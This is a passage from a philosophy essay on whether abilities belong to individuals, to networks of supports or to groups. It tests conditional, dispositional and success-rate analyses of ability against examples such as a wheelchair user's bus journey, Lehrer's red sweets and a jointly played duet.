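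Krause stops short of the radical conclusion, though. She writes that other people and things help to *constitute* an individual's agency, not merely influence it. But she denies that this makes all agency collective, and keeps a place for the individual who takes the initiative. She also denies that everything in a network is an agent. Soil responds to a plough, but it is not an agent because it cannot respond to norms, such as a standard of justice or another person's claim. Her account therefore gives proponents of the political version most of what they want, since it reveals the hidden support and explains why a society should provide it. It still treats David as an agent, and her complaint is that other people's prejudice frustrates *his* agency.

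### Two people in one network

Two people in the same network can differ in what they can do. This is an objection to the radical argument, because if the network has the ability, it shouldn't matter which individual is in it. But some of these differences fit the argument. Krause mentions the stairs to her campus library, which help her reach the front door but stop people who need wheelchairs. Somebody built those stairs for bodies like hers, so the difference between her and a wheelchair user reflects a choice about the building.

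Other cases are harder to explain in this way. Suppose two sisters grow up in one house with the same piano, the same teacher and the same patient neighbours. One practises and the other doesn't, and now only the first can play Beethoven's "Moonlight" Sonata. Nobody designed the piano to suit one sister and exclude the other. The sisters share the network that makes learning to play possible, so that network doesn't determine which of them can play.

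The best reply is that the sisters are in different networks, because each is part of her own. Reynolds counts opposable thumbs among the supports of an ability, and could also count trained fingers and a memory for music. Replacing one sister with the other would therefore change the network. Reynolds and Landre describe a similar, real contrast between Reynolds's two grandfathers. One had damaged lungs and, after resisting the idea for a while, got an electric wheelchair that let him travel a mile or more from home. The other could not use such a chair because a stroke had paralysed half his body. Reynolds and Landre attribute the difference partly to the impairments themselves, and not only to attitudes or surroundings.

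The reply explains why the sisters differ, but it changes the claim that the network determines which actions are possible. If "the network" means everything around a person, the difference between the sisters shows that the claim is false. If it also includes the person, the claim is true but no longer counts against individual ability. Someone who thinks the ability belongs to the sister who practised can agree that she is part of what determines which actions are possible.

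A defender of the radical argument can answer by keeping the person the same and changing the place. If Ana moved to a city where every bus has steps, she could no longer get to work by bus, although nothing about her had changed. Comparing two people in one place shows that the person matters, but Ana's case shows that the place matters too. Similarly, two fields can differ in area only because of their width, or only because of their length, but it makes no sense to say that the area belongs to either dimension. So the sisters do not prove that the whole ability lies inside the one who can play.

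A person still differs from the rest of her network. If the sister who practised moves abroad, the old piano and the neighbours stay behind, and nobody in that house can play the sonata any more. She can play it in any city that has a piano. Reynolds could say that she has taken only one of the supports with her, since she still needs a piano. But that would make it hard to explain what she has on the journey, when no piano is within reach but she can still play in the general sense.

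## The conditional defence of individual ability

The sister who practised still has the ability to play the "Moonlight" Sonata when she is on a train with no piano. One way to explain this is with a conditional, a statement of the form "if this happened, that would happen". If she sat down at a piano and tried to play the sonata, she would play it, and her sister wouldn't. Many philosophers have defined ability this way. On the conditional analysis, an agent S has the ability to do A if and only if S would do A if S tried to do A.

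Anyone who accepts this has a short reply to both interdependence arguments. "Ana would get to work if she tried" is a statement about Ana, and it can be true of her no matter how many other people help make it true.

### From Hume to the nearest situation

The idea goes back at least to the philosopher David Hume. In a 1748 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he defines liberty as a power to act or not to act according to what we will, so that if we choose to move, we may. He thought this liberty belonged to "every one who is not a prisoner and in chains". G. E. Moore took up the idea in 1912. In *Agentive Modals and Agentive Modality*, Kearl and Wallace treat A. J. Ayer's 1954 version as perhaps the classic one. According to Ayer, when I say that I could have acted otherwise, part of what I mean is that I would have done so if I had chosen to.

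Ayer was thinking about determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. If ability depends on what people would do if they chose differently, they can be able to do things that they were always going to leave undone. A conditional can be true of someone whatever explains why it is true. This made the analysis useful to Ayer, and it also matters for abilities that depend on other people, such as bus drivers.

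Later philosophers mostly replaced choosing with trying, and they also got a clearer account of conditionals from Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, who worked on the subject in the late 1960s and early 1970s. To evaluate "if she tried, she would succeed", we start from the actual situation, change only as much as we must for her to try, and see what follows. In Stalnaker's notation, f(p, w) is the situation most like w in which p is true. The analysis then becomes:

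S has the ability to do A in situation w if and only if S does A in f(S tries to do A, w).

Suppose Ana has the day off and stays at home. In the nearest situation in which she tries to get to work, the same bus comes with the same ramp and the same obliging driver. He lowers the ramp because she asks, and she arrives. So she has the ability to get to work. If the ramp has jammed, it is still jammed in the nearest situation in which she tries, so she lacks the ability.

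Read this way, the analysis is about specific ability. The sister on the train would not play if she tried now, because she has no piano there. In *Agentive Modals*, Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016) propose that, roughly, someone has a general ability if she has the specific ability in a large enough share of normal situations. Which situations count as normal depends on the action, so the normal situations for playing a sonata presumably include a piano.

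### Who the conditional is about

A defender of individual ability can accept that Ana cannot use her ability unless a driver lowers the ramp, but reject the modest argument's further assumption that the ability is hers alone only if she could use it without such help. On the conditional analysis, whether Ana has the ability depends on whether she would get to work if she tried. We hold the ramp and the driver fixed when we assess this, along with the road and the weather. They affect whether she has the ability, but the ability we are assessing is still Ana's.

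By the same test, the driver has abilities of his own. If he tried, he would lower the ramp, and he would get Ana to work provided she wanted to go. So there may be two abilities here, each depending on the other person, rather than one ability with two owners. This doesn't quite prove that Ana's ability is hers alone, because the form of the analysis also allows S to be two people, and Ana and the driver would get her to work if *they* tried. The pair may therefore have an ability as well.

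According to the radical argument, an ability belongs to whatever determines which actions are possible. The defender can answer that it belongs to whoever would try to act. A network of roads, ramps and people doesn't try to do anything, unless it is an agent. The analysis also explains why both the person and the place matter. Only one of the two sisters would play if she tried, and "Ana would get to work by bus if she tried" would be false in a city where every bus has steps.

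Reynolds could accept all these conditionals. A conditional that becomes false when the buses change seems to describe a relation between Ana and her city, which is what Reynolds thinks an ability is. Making Ana the subject of the sentence doesn't make the ability hers, since we could also make the bus service the subject and say that it is such that Ana would get to work if she tried.

The defender needs a better reason than grammar for attributing the ability to Ana, and the obvious one is that whether she gets to work depends on her will. A critic will correctly reply that it also depends on the driver's, but if both do their parts, Ana is the one who gets to work. The defence therefore relies on being able to say who does what, which is harder in some cases than in Ana's.

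### Sweets that Larry cannot touch

The best-known objection comes from the philosopher Keith Lehrer, who in 1968 imagined being offered a bowl of sweets that included small red sugar balls. He has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood, and cannot touch one. Yet if he had chosen to take one, he might well have taken it, because he may have no aversion in the nearest situation where he makes that choice. In later versions, a man called Larry has the same aversion but would take a sweet if he tried, so the conditional is true of him even though he lacks the ability.

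One reply is to deny the conditional. Perhaps Larry would still have his phobia in the nearest situation in which he tries, and would reach out and then recoil. Mandelkern and colleagues have some sympathy with this reply, but also mention a man in a coma. He would have to be conscious to try to take a walk, so if he tried, he would presumably succeed. This conditional is hard to deny, but it is just as hard to believe that he can take a walk.

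Another reply is that Larry *is* able to take a sweet and merely can't bring himself to. Southwood and Gilabert (2016), in *Ability and Volitional Incapacity*, argue that this distinction either fails to deal with cases like Larry's or deals with them but gets wrong obvious cases in which people have an ability without satisfying the conditional. The reply also conflicts with ordinary usage, since we normally count a severe phobia as a reason why somebody can't do something.

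In 1973 Donald Davidson proposed that the first half of the conditional should not contain a verb of action, or any verb that invites the question "But can she do that?" In his version, someone can do a thing intentionally if she would do it given desires and beliefs that make it reasonable. Wanting a red sweet is not an action, so we no longer have to ask whether Larry can try. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, his phobia may also make him incapable of wanting one, so the same problem arises again. Schlosser's *Traditional Compatibilism Reformulated and Defended* instead gives conditional accounts of both the ability to choose otherwise and the ability to do otherwise. The obvious worry is that Lehrer's question about the first conditional also applies to the second.

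Larry's trouble is internal, so his case counts against the conditional analysis without directly supporting either interdependence argument. It also reveals a gap that matters for them. The analysis starts with a person's trying and treats everything else as circumstances, but sometimes whether she tries depends on somebody else. Suppose Ana panics at the thought of buses and can set out only when a friend rings to encourage her. If the friend forgets one day, the conditional may still be true, because the nearest situation in which Ana tries may be one in which the friend remembers. The analysis then implies that Ana can get to work that day, although she can't leave the house.

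### The missed putt

In Lehrer's example, someone satisfies the conditional without having the ability. The reverse can also happen, as when a good golfer tries an easy putt and misses. Since she did try, the nearest situation in which she tries is the actual one, and she fails there, so the conditional is false. But most of us would say that she was able to make the putt.

Some defenders reply that she lacked only the specific ability and kept the general ability to sink putts like that one. I find this hard to reconcile with what a specific ability is meant to be, because she had the ball, the putter and a clear line to the hole, and nothing stood in her way. It seems better to weaken the conditional. Southwood and Gilabert's formulation requires only that the agent would be *sufficiently likely* to succeed. The golfer passes that test, and so does Ana on a morning when her bus, which rarely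 breaks down, does so halfway to the office.

Mandelkern and colleagues offer a different repair. Their golfer, Jones, aims to the left of a tree, and a freak gust carries the ball off course. If he had tried to aim to the right, he would have made the shot. On their account, someone can do A if there is some *practically available* action B such that she would do A if she tried to do B. In the earlier notation:

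An agent S can do an action A in a world w if and only if, for some practically available action B, S does A in f(S tries to do B, w), the world that would result if S tried to do B in w.

B need not be the same action as A. This covers things people can do only when they aren't trying to. For example, a healthy man can breathe normally for the next five minutes, but he would probably start breathing oddly if he concentrated on it. He can breathe normally by getting on with some work instead.

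The defence depends on which actions are practically available. Mandelkern and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the example of Lizzie, who is in a plane that is falling fast. One of a hundred buttons turns on the autopilot and the rest ignite the fuel, but she doesn't know which is which. She could press the button that would save everyone. But if the crew asked whether anyone could turn on the autopilot and she said "I can!", they would have good reason to be angry with her.

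So Mandelkern and colleagues suggest that an action is typically available only if the agent could reasonably choose it as a way to reach the goal, which requires her to know that it is one. They allow two readings. Given only what Lizzie knows, she can't turn on the autopilot. Given all the facts, she can, and a bystander who knew the answer might say that she just has to press the seventh button. Ana's case can work the same way. If the bus company renumbers its routes overnight without telling her, she can still get to work given all the facts, but not given only what she knows.

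This also seems to deal with Larry's case, since he could not reasonably decide to take a red sweet. But Kearl and Wallace describe Mari, whose well-meaning therapist has misled her into thinking she has no phobia. Mari could reasonably decide to take a sweet, but she still can't take one. Switching to the reading that includes all the facts may rule her out, but only because one of those facts is that she can't take one.

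Kearl and Wallace's deeper complaint is that such accounts take for granted the ability to perform *basic actions*, such as raising an arm, which we do without doing anything else first. They make the same complaint about an account David Lewis sketched in notes published after his death. For Lewis, an agent can do something if some basic action would amount to doing it and there is no obstacle to that basic action.

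Mandelkern and colleagues say they want to clarify what "can" means, not to reduce ability to something else. That is a fair aim for a theory of language, but it limits the theory's use against the radical argument. Someone who thinks no ability belongs to an individual will want to know why raising an arm is an exception. An account that starts by assuming individuals have such abilities can't be used to persuade her.

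### A dart, a spell and a prison guard

The objections so far apply to the conditional analysis whether or not anyone depends on anyone else. Dependence raises another objection. If we hold a helper fixed, the helper's contribution may count towards the agent's ability, and the agent may end up with abilities she doesn't seem to have.

Santorio gives an example in *Ability as Dependence Modality*. Ben is a mediocre darts player, but his friend Camille is a magician who will cast a spell to guide the dart to the target as soon as it leaves his hand. If Ben tried to hit the target, he would hit it. Yet on at least one natural reading, "Ben is able to hit the target on this throw" doesn't sound true.

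Santorio concludes that an ability requires more than guaranteed success. Whether the agent succeeds must also depend on her intrinsic features, given the laws of nature and certain background facts. To test this for Ben, we keep him as he is, vary whether Camille is present, and see what happens when he throws. He hits the target in some of these situations and misses in others, so his intrinsic features don't determine whether he succeeds. In Santorio's view, it is then neither true nor false that he is able to hit the target.

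The test gives different results for Ana depending on what we count as background. If working ramps and willing drivers are among the background facts, her own features settle that she will get to work when she sets out, so she is able to. If we let the ramps and drivers vary as we let Camille vary, Ana is in the same position as Ben. Santorio thinks that context determines what belongs in the background, and that ascriptions of ability are extremely sensitive to context. That seems right as an account of how people talk, but it means we can't use the test to show that a critic of individual ability is wrong to move the ramp out of the background.

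In an invented case closer to Ana's, a prisoner sits in a cell whose door handle does nothing. A guard watching her on camera has decided to open the door whenever she tries the handle. She doesn't know this and has never tried the handle. Since she would leave if she tried, the conditional analysis implies that she is able to leave. Many people would hesitate to agree, because the power to open the door seems to belong to the guard.

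The defender's boldest answer is to accept the result. Someone has to open the door for the prisoner, but someone also has to lower the ramp for Ana, and a night porter has to let a hotel guest out after midnight. If the prisoner can't leave because somebody else must act and could refuse, then the guest can't leave either.

The defender can also explain the hesitation, which probably comes partly from the prisoner's ignorance. Like Lizzie, she doesn't know which action would work. Someone who does know could naturally say, "She can leave, she just has to try the handle." If we still hesitate once she has found out, that may be because the guard could change his mind tomorrow. Her ability is then precarious, but she can still have it, just as people can have jobs they might lose.

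The conditional analysis has more trouble explaining why Ana's ability seems so much more solid than the prisoner's. Kikkert argues in *Ability's two dimensions of robustness* that people with an ability have the kind of control that separates it from luck, and can also use it in a variety of circumstances. Ana can get to work with any driver on the rota, while the prisoner can leave only while this guard is on duty. But the simple conditional concerns only the nearest situation, in which that guard is on duty. To capture the difference, a defender has to consider a wider range of situations, as some philosophers do when they treat abilities as dispositions or as rates of success.

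Another possible answer to both cases is that ascribing an ability only *suggests* a non-accidental link between the agent and what she does. Mandelkern and colleagues are inclined towards this view, though they leave open whether an ability requires such a link. A speaker can normally take back a suggestion without contradicting herself. "The prisoner can leave, though only because the guard will let her out" is a sensible remark, which supports the defender. "Ben is able to hit the target, though only because Camille will steer the dart" is more awkward, but it isn't nonsense.

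### Speaking through an interpreter

Suppose Marta, an engineer who knows no Japanese, has to warn a meeting in Osaka that a bridge is unsafe. An interpreter beside her translates each of her sentences. If Marta tried to warn the meeting, she would succeed. It seems right to say she is able to, even though she depends on the interpreter for every word the audience understands.

A critic may object that the analysis also implies that Marta can speak Japanese, since Japanese comes out whenever she tries to get her message across. The defender has a good reply. The conditional requires that *Marta* would speak Japanese if she tried, not merely that somebody would, and she would actually speak English and wait. Saying that she can speak Japanese is also false, not just misleading, since "Marta can speak Japanese, though only because she has an interpreter" sounds like a joke, unlike the remark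 about the prisoner.

It is harder to judge whether Marta can *address the meeting in Japanese* than whether she can warn the meeting or speak Japanese. The message is hers and the audience hears it in Japanese, but the interpreter chooses the words. Some people would say that she addresses the meeting in Japanese with help, and others that she addresses it in English and the interpreter translates. Asking what would happen if she tried doesn't settle this, because both sides agree about everything that would happen in the room. They disagree about which parts of it Marta would be doing.

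Another of Santorio's cases raises a similar doubt. Ava is a skilled darts player, but just before she throws, a magician called Hermione takes control of her body and moves her arm to make a perfect throw. Several speakers Santorio consulted denied that Ava was able to hit the target on that throw, though others found it acceptable to say that she was. We have to decide whether a throw that Hermione controls is Ava's throw before we can say whether Ava would hit the target if she tried.

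The same decision is easy for much of what Ana does, since she asks for the ramp and steers her chair on board herself. But on the narrower version of the modest argument, an ability is shared if somebody else must do part of the action. If Ana and the driver jointly perform the action of travelling across town, then "Ana would do it if she tried" leaves out one of the people doing it. If his driving is instead a separate action from her travelling, the conditional is true as it stands and the ability is hers.

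## The volitional defence of individual ability

The conditional analysis is one version of a broader idea, that an ability belongs to the agent on whose will the action depends. Someone could accept this idea and still think that "she would do it if she tried" states it too crudely. "Volitional analysis" is a working label for any view of this kind, not an established name. Southwood and Gilabert come close to this label when they state the conditional analysis in terms of a "volitional attitude or response". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these views "hypothetical" theories, because they concern what an agent would do if she willed certain things. On all these views, if you are able to do something, whether you do it depends mostly or entirely on your will.

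That thought rules out the ramp and the road, but the driver is harder to rule out because he has a will of his own.

### Masks and finks

In the 2000s Michael Fara, Michael Smith and Kadri Vihvelin returned to the conditional analysis with a new explanation of why it fails. They suspected that the fault lay with simple conditionals, which also fail for the powers of objects. On a simple conditional analysis, a vase is fragile if and only if it would break if something struck it. Clarke's packed vase is a counterexample, because it is fragile but would not break if struck, since the packing *masks* its fragility. A *fink* instead removes the disposition at the moment of testing. For example, a glass might be fragile now but turn to steel if anything were about to strike it. In a version by David Lewis that Santorio discusses, a sorcerer who is fond of a fragile glass is ready to cast a protective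 spell on it, so the glass would survive a blow, but only because of the sorcerer.

Finks can also work in reverse. *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (Vetter and Jaster 2017) describes a dead wire with a device that would make it live as soon as anybody touched it. The wire would conduct electricity if touched, but it does not yet have the disposition to do so. Larry is in a similar position, since he would gain the ability to take a red sweet only by becoming able to try.

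Clarke calls Fara, Smith and Vihvelin the "new dispositionalists", because they explain abilities in terms of dispositions. Fara's version, from 2008, is the simplest:

An agent S has the ability to do A in circumstances C if and only if S has the disposition to do A when, in C, S tries to do A.

On this view, a jammed ramp masks Ana's ability just as the packing masks the vase's fragility. She wouldn't get to work if she tried, but she hasn't lost the ability. The same goes for a gymnast who can't manage a handstand on a rocking boat, and for a golfer who misses because a gust of wind blows the ball away from the hole.

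Dispositions also suit a defender of individual ability because they usually depend on a thing's intrinsic properties. On Vihvelin's 2004 definition, roughly, an agent is able to do something if she has some intrinsic property such that, if she tried and kept that property for long enough, her trying and the property would together cause her to do it. Her trying and the property need to be a complete cause only as far as her own properties are concerned, so the definition allows for outside help without mentioning it. Ana contributes her effort and her skill at steering and asking, and the driver contributes the rest. The requirement that the agent keep the property deals with finks, which work by removing it, but not with the jammed ramp, because Ana could keep all her skills and still be stuck at the stop.

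The coma patient is a harder case. Fara argues that nothing has a disposition to behave in a certain way under conditions it can't be in. On this view, a rubber ball nailed to a wall can't be dropped, so it has no disposition to bounce when dropped. Likewise, a woman in a coma can't try to raise her arm, so she has no disposition to raise it when she tries. Clarke answers that a ball is still bouncy when it is nailed to a wall. If Fara were right, hardly any disposition would depend only on what its owner is like inside, and the new dispositionalists would lose a good reason for locating Ana's ability in Ana.

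Vihvelin suggests that the patient may have the disposition to raise her arm if she tries, but lacks others that people often have in mind when they speak of ability, such as the disposition to make decisions for reasons. Vetter and Jaster reply by imagining a coma that prevents all mental states but leaves intact the mechanisms that lead from one state to the next. The patient then has every disposition she needs to add 279 and 315 in her head, yet in an important sense she can't do it. They conclude that an agent with an ability must be able to *start* the action, whereas a glass can be fragile without being able to supply the blow that breaks it.

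### What is up to Ana

Clarke makes a related objection about obstacles outside the agent, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Suppose something would stop me from acting if I tried, and it isn't up to me whether it is there or whether it would stop me. I may still have the capacity to act, but "it is not up to me whether I exercise that capacity". When the ramp jams, Ana keeps all her skills, but whether she uses them to get to work is no longer up to her. Clarke therefore thinks the new dispositionalists have missed an ordinary sense of "able". The case would be different if Ana could ring the depot and get another bus, because she could then remove the obstacle.

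The new dispositionalists can reply that Ana has lost only her specific ability and that they are explaining general ability. But this concedes to the critic that on some mornings her will makes no difference, when the volitional defence was supposed to show that the ability is Ana's because its use depends on her will. The defender can still say that on mornings when the ramp works, it is up to Ana whether she goes, just as somebody who can vote only on election days still decides for herself how to vote.

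*Dispositional Abilities* (Whittle 2010) uses hyphens to mark circumstances that form part of an ability. Sally can sing, but she freezes whenever her aunt is present. She has the "global" ability to sing even while her aunt is in the room, but she lacks the "local" ability-to-sing-when-her-aunt-is-present. We can also make the circumstances part of the thing that has the power. Whittle discusses a pile of uranium with a safety mechanism that lowers boron rods to absorb the radiation if the pile reaches a critical point. The uranium has a disposition to chain-react, but the uranium-with-the-rods-lowered does not.

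Whittle thinks this choice matters little, because we can translate either kind of claim into the other. If so, "Ana has the ability-to-get-to-work-with-a-ramp" and "Ana-with-a-ramp has the ability to get to work" may report the same facts, and Reynolds and the defender of individual ability disagree partly about wording. Whittle prefers to ascribe abilities to people when discussing free will, since that debate is about particular people. But someone who wants a piano moved may care only whether two people can lift it together. The volitional idea gives a reason for choosing Ana that depends less on our purposes, which is that she forms intentions and Ana-with-a-ramp does not.

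### Acting without trying

People do many things without specifically willing them. Vetter scratches her nose while thinking about a sentence, which takes some coordination, but she doesn't decide or try to do it. A cyclist who nearly slips on a wet road makes a series of small movements to stay upright and has no time to intend any of them. If an ability were a disposition to act when one tries, neither of them would be using an ability, just as a glass that shatters when a soprano sings isn't showing its disposition to break when struck.

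A new dispositionalist could answer that both would still succeed if they tried, so they have the abilities even if the theory doesn't explain how they use them. Vetter therefore adds examples of abilities that trying interferes with. Nobody can play absent-mindedly with her jewellery by trying to. Some people move gracefully until they make an effort to be graceful. A brilliant poet may struggle for days to write a poem that then comes to her while she is washing up.

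Fara allows indirect ways of trying. He often gets to sleep by closing his eyes and doing long division in his head, and he counts that as trying to sleep. Perhaps the poet, too, tries to write by going for a walk. Vetter objects that this makes trying too easy. A deaf man can help himself to hear by having an operation, but that doesn't mean he is able to hear now. Vetter can't jump three metres high, though she could get on a trampoline, which would help.

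The trampoline example is awkward for anyone defending Ana's ability, because getting on a bus to cross town looks a lot like getting on a trampoline to jump three metres. The best explanation of the difference may be that "jump" usually means "jump unaided", whereas "get to work" doesn't mean "get to work unaided". Whether an ability counts as Ana's own would then depend partly on how we describe what she does.

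Vetter and Jaster also point out that dispositions have to manifest fairly reliably, while some abilities don't. Usain Bolt had the ability to run 100 metres in 9.58 seconds, though he almost always failed when he tried. They consider leaving out the will and defining an ability as a disposition to do something successfully when one does it at all. But then Bolt would also count as able to run 100 metres in under five seconds, because if he did run it that fast, he would certainly do so successfully.

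In each of these cases, the ability is still the agent's own. The poet wrote the poem, even though it came without effort. So when an action depends on someone's will in the straightforward way that Fara's formula requires, that dependence can be a good sign of whose ability it is, but it isn't what makes every ability someone's own.

### Ana's success rate

In *Agents' Abilities*, Jaster keeps the link with the will but doesn't treat abilities as dispositions. Nor does she rely on a single conditional about the nearest situation. In a simplified form, her "success view" is:

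S has the ability to do A if and only if S does A in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which S intends to do A.

Jaster calls this proportion the *modal success rate*. To find it, we divide the number of relevant situations in which S intends to do A and does it by the number in which S intends to do A. It differs from a track record, which covers only what has happened. A woman who has tried something once and failed may still have a high rate if she would succeed in most of the other relevant situations.

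Like Davidson, Jaster avoids verbs of action, so her definition refers to intending instead of trying. Her view also gives the right answer about the coma patient. If the patient is in a coma at the start of every relevant situation, she never forms the intention. The proportion is then either zero or undefined, and she lacks the ability.

To apply this to Ana, suppose that every bus has a ramp, and that she gets to work in 92 of 100 relevant situations in which she intends to go by bus. In the other eight, a ramp jams or a bus breaks down. If half of the buses have no ramp, she fails in the 50 situations in which one of those buses comes and succeeds in 92 per cent of the other 50, which makes 46 successes out of 100. But with the same buses, her success rate is 92 per cent again if we count only the situations in which a bus with a ramp comes.

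| Situations that count as relevant | Ana intends to get to work | She gets there | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every bus has a ramp | 100 | 92 | 92% |
| Half of the buses have a ramp | 100 | 46 | 46% |
| Half have a ramp, and we count only those | 50 | 46 | 92% |
| The ramp has jammed | 100 | 0 | 0% |

Ana has the same body and the same skills throughout the table. Whether she is able to get to work depends on which situations we count, and the success view leaves that to context. According to Jaster, we sometimes hold fixed only the agent's internal features, and sometimes some of her surroundings as well.

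The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the objection to letting context decide that an agent's abilities shouldn't depend on the interests of whoever is talking about her. A defender can reply that speakers' interests settle only which question they are asking, and that once they have chosen the situations, the rate is a matter of fact. But Reynolds could accept every figure in the table and still disagree with the defender about whether a rate that halves when a company buys cheaper buses measures something about Ana.

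Jaster also allows for degrees of ability. In her toy model, reliability (R) is the proportion of successes, and achievement (A) is the average quality of the performance, with failures scoring zero. The overall success rate is then:

SR = (m × R) + (n × A)

The weights m and n depend on what matters in the context. Suppose Ana is on time in 80 of her 92 successes, which score 1 each, and late in the other 12, which score 0.5 each. Her reliability is 0.92 and her achievement is (80 + 6) ÷ 100, or 0.86. If both weights are 0.5, her overall rate is 0.89. A more punctual driver would raise this rate without any change in Ana, as one would expect if the rate measures how well she does in her surroundings and not just what she brings to them.

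### Kenny's playing cards

A success doesn't always show an ability. In 1975 the philosopher Anthony Kenny gave the example of a hopeless darts player who hits the bull's-eye once in a lifetime. He also observed that, given a pack of cards (presumably face down), he could pick out on request a card that was either red or black, but he couldn't pick out a red one on request, or a black one. Kenny was arguing that ability is not a kind of possibility. If it is possible that a card is red or black, then it is possible that it is red or possible that it is black, but the same inference fails for ability.

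The cards are also a problem for the simple conditional analysis. Suppose Kenny tries to pick a red card and happens to draw the seven of hearts. On this analysis, the draw counts in favour of his ability, just as the golfer's missed putt counts against hers. The analysis therefore implies that he was able to pick a red card, when he was only lucky. The success view avoids this result. If he is equally likely to draw any of the 52 cards, his success rate is 50 per cent for picking a red card (26 out of 52) and 100 per cent for picking a card that is red or black. If the context requires 80 per cent, he has the ability to pick a card that is red or black, but not the ability to pick a red card or the ability to pick a black one.

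But an agent can have a perfect success rate without having control. Suppose a conjuror makes sure that Kenny always draws a red card. Kenny then succeeds whenever he intends to draw a red card, but he would also draw a red card if he wanted a black one, so the colour doesn't depend on his will. The philosopher Helen Steward thinks of actions as exercises of "two-way powers", which an agent can either use or not use at a given moment. A volitional analysis seems to need a similar condition, that what happens would be different if the agent willed something different.

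Ana has this kind of control. When she intends to go to work she nearly always gets there, and when she intends to stay at home she stays at home. By contrast, a minibus takes one man to a day centre every Monday, whether or not he wants to go. When he does want to go, he always gets there, so his success rate is higher than Ana's. He may need a ramp and a driver just as much as she does, but unlike her, he doesn't control where he goes. This explains why a person can need help and still have an ability of their own. It also gives the critic an argument, because the difference between Ana and the man may lie entirely in how other people respond to what they want.

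### Ana's will and the driver's

Asking whose will the trip depends on separates Ana from the ramp, but English speakers also describe things without a will as "able". Santorio mentions steel able to withstand a pressure of 100 tons and a campus mall able to hold 10,000 people, and he denies that the meaning of "able" involves agency. In this sense, the bus service is able to get Ana to work. A defender can reply that the usual definition restricts abilities to agents, so steel has powers but not abilities. That won't persuade a critic who thinks this restriction was the original mistake.

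The driver is an agent on any definition. Suppose that every bus has a ramp but one driver in four refuses to lower it. If the refusals are spread evenly, Ana's success rate drops from 92 per cent to 69. A refusal lowers the rate just as a missing ramp would, so we can't tell from the figure whether somebody decided not to help her. Now suppose that a willing driver intends to get Ana to work on 100 mornings. If she is waiting at the stop on all of them, he might succeed on 92. If she stays at home on half of them, he succeeds on 46. Each of them has a high success rate only if we hold the other's willingness fixed.

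A critic could compare the driver to Lewis's sorcerer, and say that Ana gets to work thanks to him and not to any ability of her own. But Ana gets the driver's help by asking for it, whereas the glass does nothing to bring about the sorcerer's help. Ana and the driver also usually intend different things. She intends to get to work, and chooses the bus and the stop for that purpose. The trip depends on the driver's will, but he needn't intend that she get to work. He intends to drive his route and let people on and off, and on most mornings he doesn't know where she is going.

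Counting the wills involved would in any case be a poor way to decide whose ability it is. Suppose the bus company fits a button so that passengers can lower the ramp themselves. If the drivers always lowered it when Ana asked, she can board the same buses as before. It would be strange if the button had turned an ability she shared with the driver into one that is hers alone. She may still prefer the button, because a driver could refuse.

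It is harder to say whose ability it is when the helper has the same goal. A personal assistant who helps a woman out of bed also intends that she get up. If he lifts her only because she asks, and stops when she tells him to, his intention follows hers, and there is still some reason to call the ability hers. But when two people sing a duet, both intend to perform it, neither takes instructions from the other, and the duet ends if either stops, so the performance depends equally on both wills.

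## Abilities that several agents hold together

Suppose Hannah can play the piano and Jane can play the flute. According to Vetter's book *Potentiality* (2015), they can then play a duet for flute and piano together. Collins quotes this example in *Abilities and Obligations* and adds that it holds even if Hannah and Jane have never met. Neither woman can play the duet alone, so the ability seems to belong to them jointly.

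This *joint ability* differs from an ability that two people have in common. Albertzart points out that you and I may both be able to crochet without being able to crochet together. It also differs from a company's ability to raise its wages, because many philosophers think that a company is an agent in its own right. Collins follows the philosopher Carol Rovane, who holds that a group is an agent only when there is a commitment to making the group's beliefs, preferences and other attitudes fit together. Hannah and Jane have no such commitment, and neither do Ana and her bus driver, so each pair is a *non-agentive group*, which consists of agents but is not an agent itself.

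### A crowd and a forest path

Collins is mainly interested in much larger groups, such as the mob that stormed the US Capitol. Its members had various motives and no common set of beliefs, but together they could storm the building. Members such as Jacob and Joe could each play their part, but neither could ensure that the other acted at the right time. Because the storming depended on how the members' actions fitted together, Collins thinks there is a reason to ascribe the ability to the mob as a whole.

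She also argues that a group can keep an ability while its members' abilities change. For example, humanity can still make the Earth uninhabitable if one person can no longer afford to fly but another becomes able to cut down trees. Philosophers call something *multiply realisable* if different arrangements of parts can produce it. Ascribing the ability to humanity saves us from listing what billions of people can do and updating the list every day.

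Collins's remaining reason is that group abilities help to explain things. For example, shoppers and sellers bring about a standard price for milk, although most of them never think about the market as a whole. Their individual greed and thoughtlessness partly explain the price, but Collins thinks the explanation is more unified if it says that the participants in the market were able to produce it. She claims that her reasons together give fairly strong support to the view that groups have abilities, but not that any of them proves it.

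A clear strip through a forest might exist because the plants happened to grow that way, or because thousands of people took the same route over the years and wore down a path that none of them could have cleared alone. We care which of these happened, and Collins thinks we mark the difference by talking about ability.

A sceptic can reply that the path is the combined effect of many people using their own ability to walk. Collins answers that a list of individual abilities leaves out how the walks were related, for example that they were close enough together in time. She says that a sceptic who adds those relations has a strong reason to accept a group ability as well. That doesn't seem to follow, because the sceptic can say that people walked there often enough to stop the plants growing back, and this fact about the walks doesn't obviously require another ability. The duet is a better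 example, because Hannah and Jane would play it together, whereas the path is a side effect of people going somewhere else.

### When a group is able to do something

Collins offers a definition, which in slightly different words is:

A group that is not itself an agent is able to produce an outcome X if and only if each member is able to do their part in a pattern of group behaviour that will robustly secure X.

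The requirement that *each member is able* to do something means group abilities depend on individual ones. Collins doesn't define individual ability, but assumes the right definition will mention a person's will, choices or intentions. She speaks of behaviour instead of action to include habits and deliberate omissions.

Collins doesn't require the members to know about the pattern. Other philosophers ask for more. Felix Pinkert requires each person to believe that her part is needed, Sean Aas requires the group to try, and Anne Schwenkenbecher requires that the members could in principle combine their contributions on purpose. The milk buyers wouldn't meet Pinkert's or Aas's requirement. Collins also thinks some outcomes might come about only if people don't combine their efforts on purpose, much as a person can fall asleep only by not trying to.

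A member's part can also be very small. Suppose two journalists, Anna and Berta, each know a different scandalous fact, and the government will fall if both facts come out. A third journalist, Carol, knows nothing of interest. By this definition Anna, Berta and Carol are together able to bring down the government, because Carol can do her part by staying out of the way. The same reasoning gives this ability to the whole of humanity. Collins accepts this and says only that mentioning it would often be pointless.

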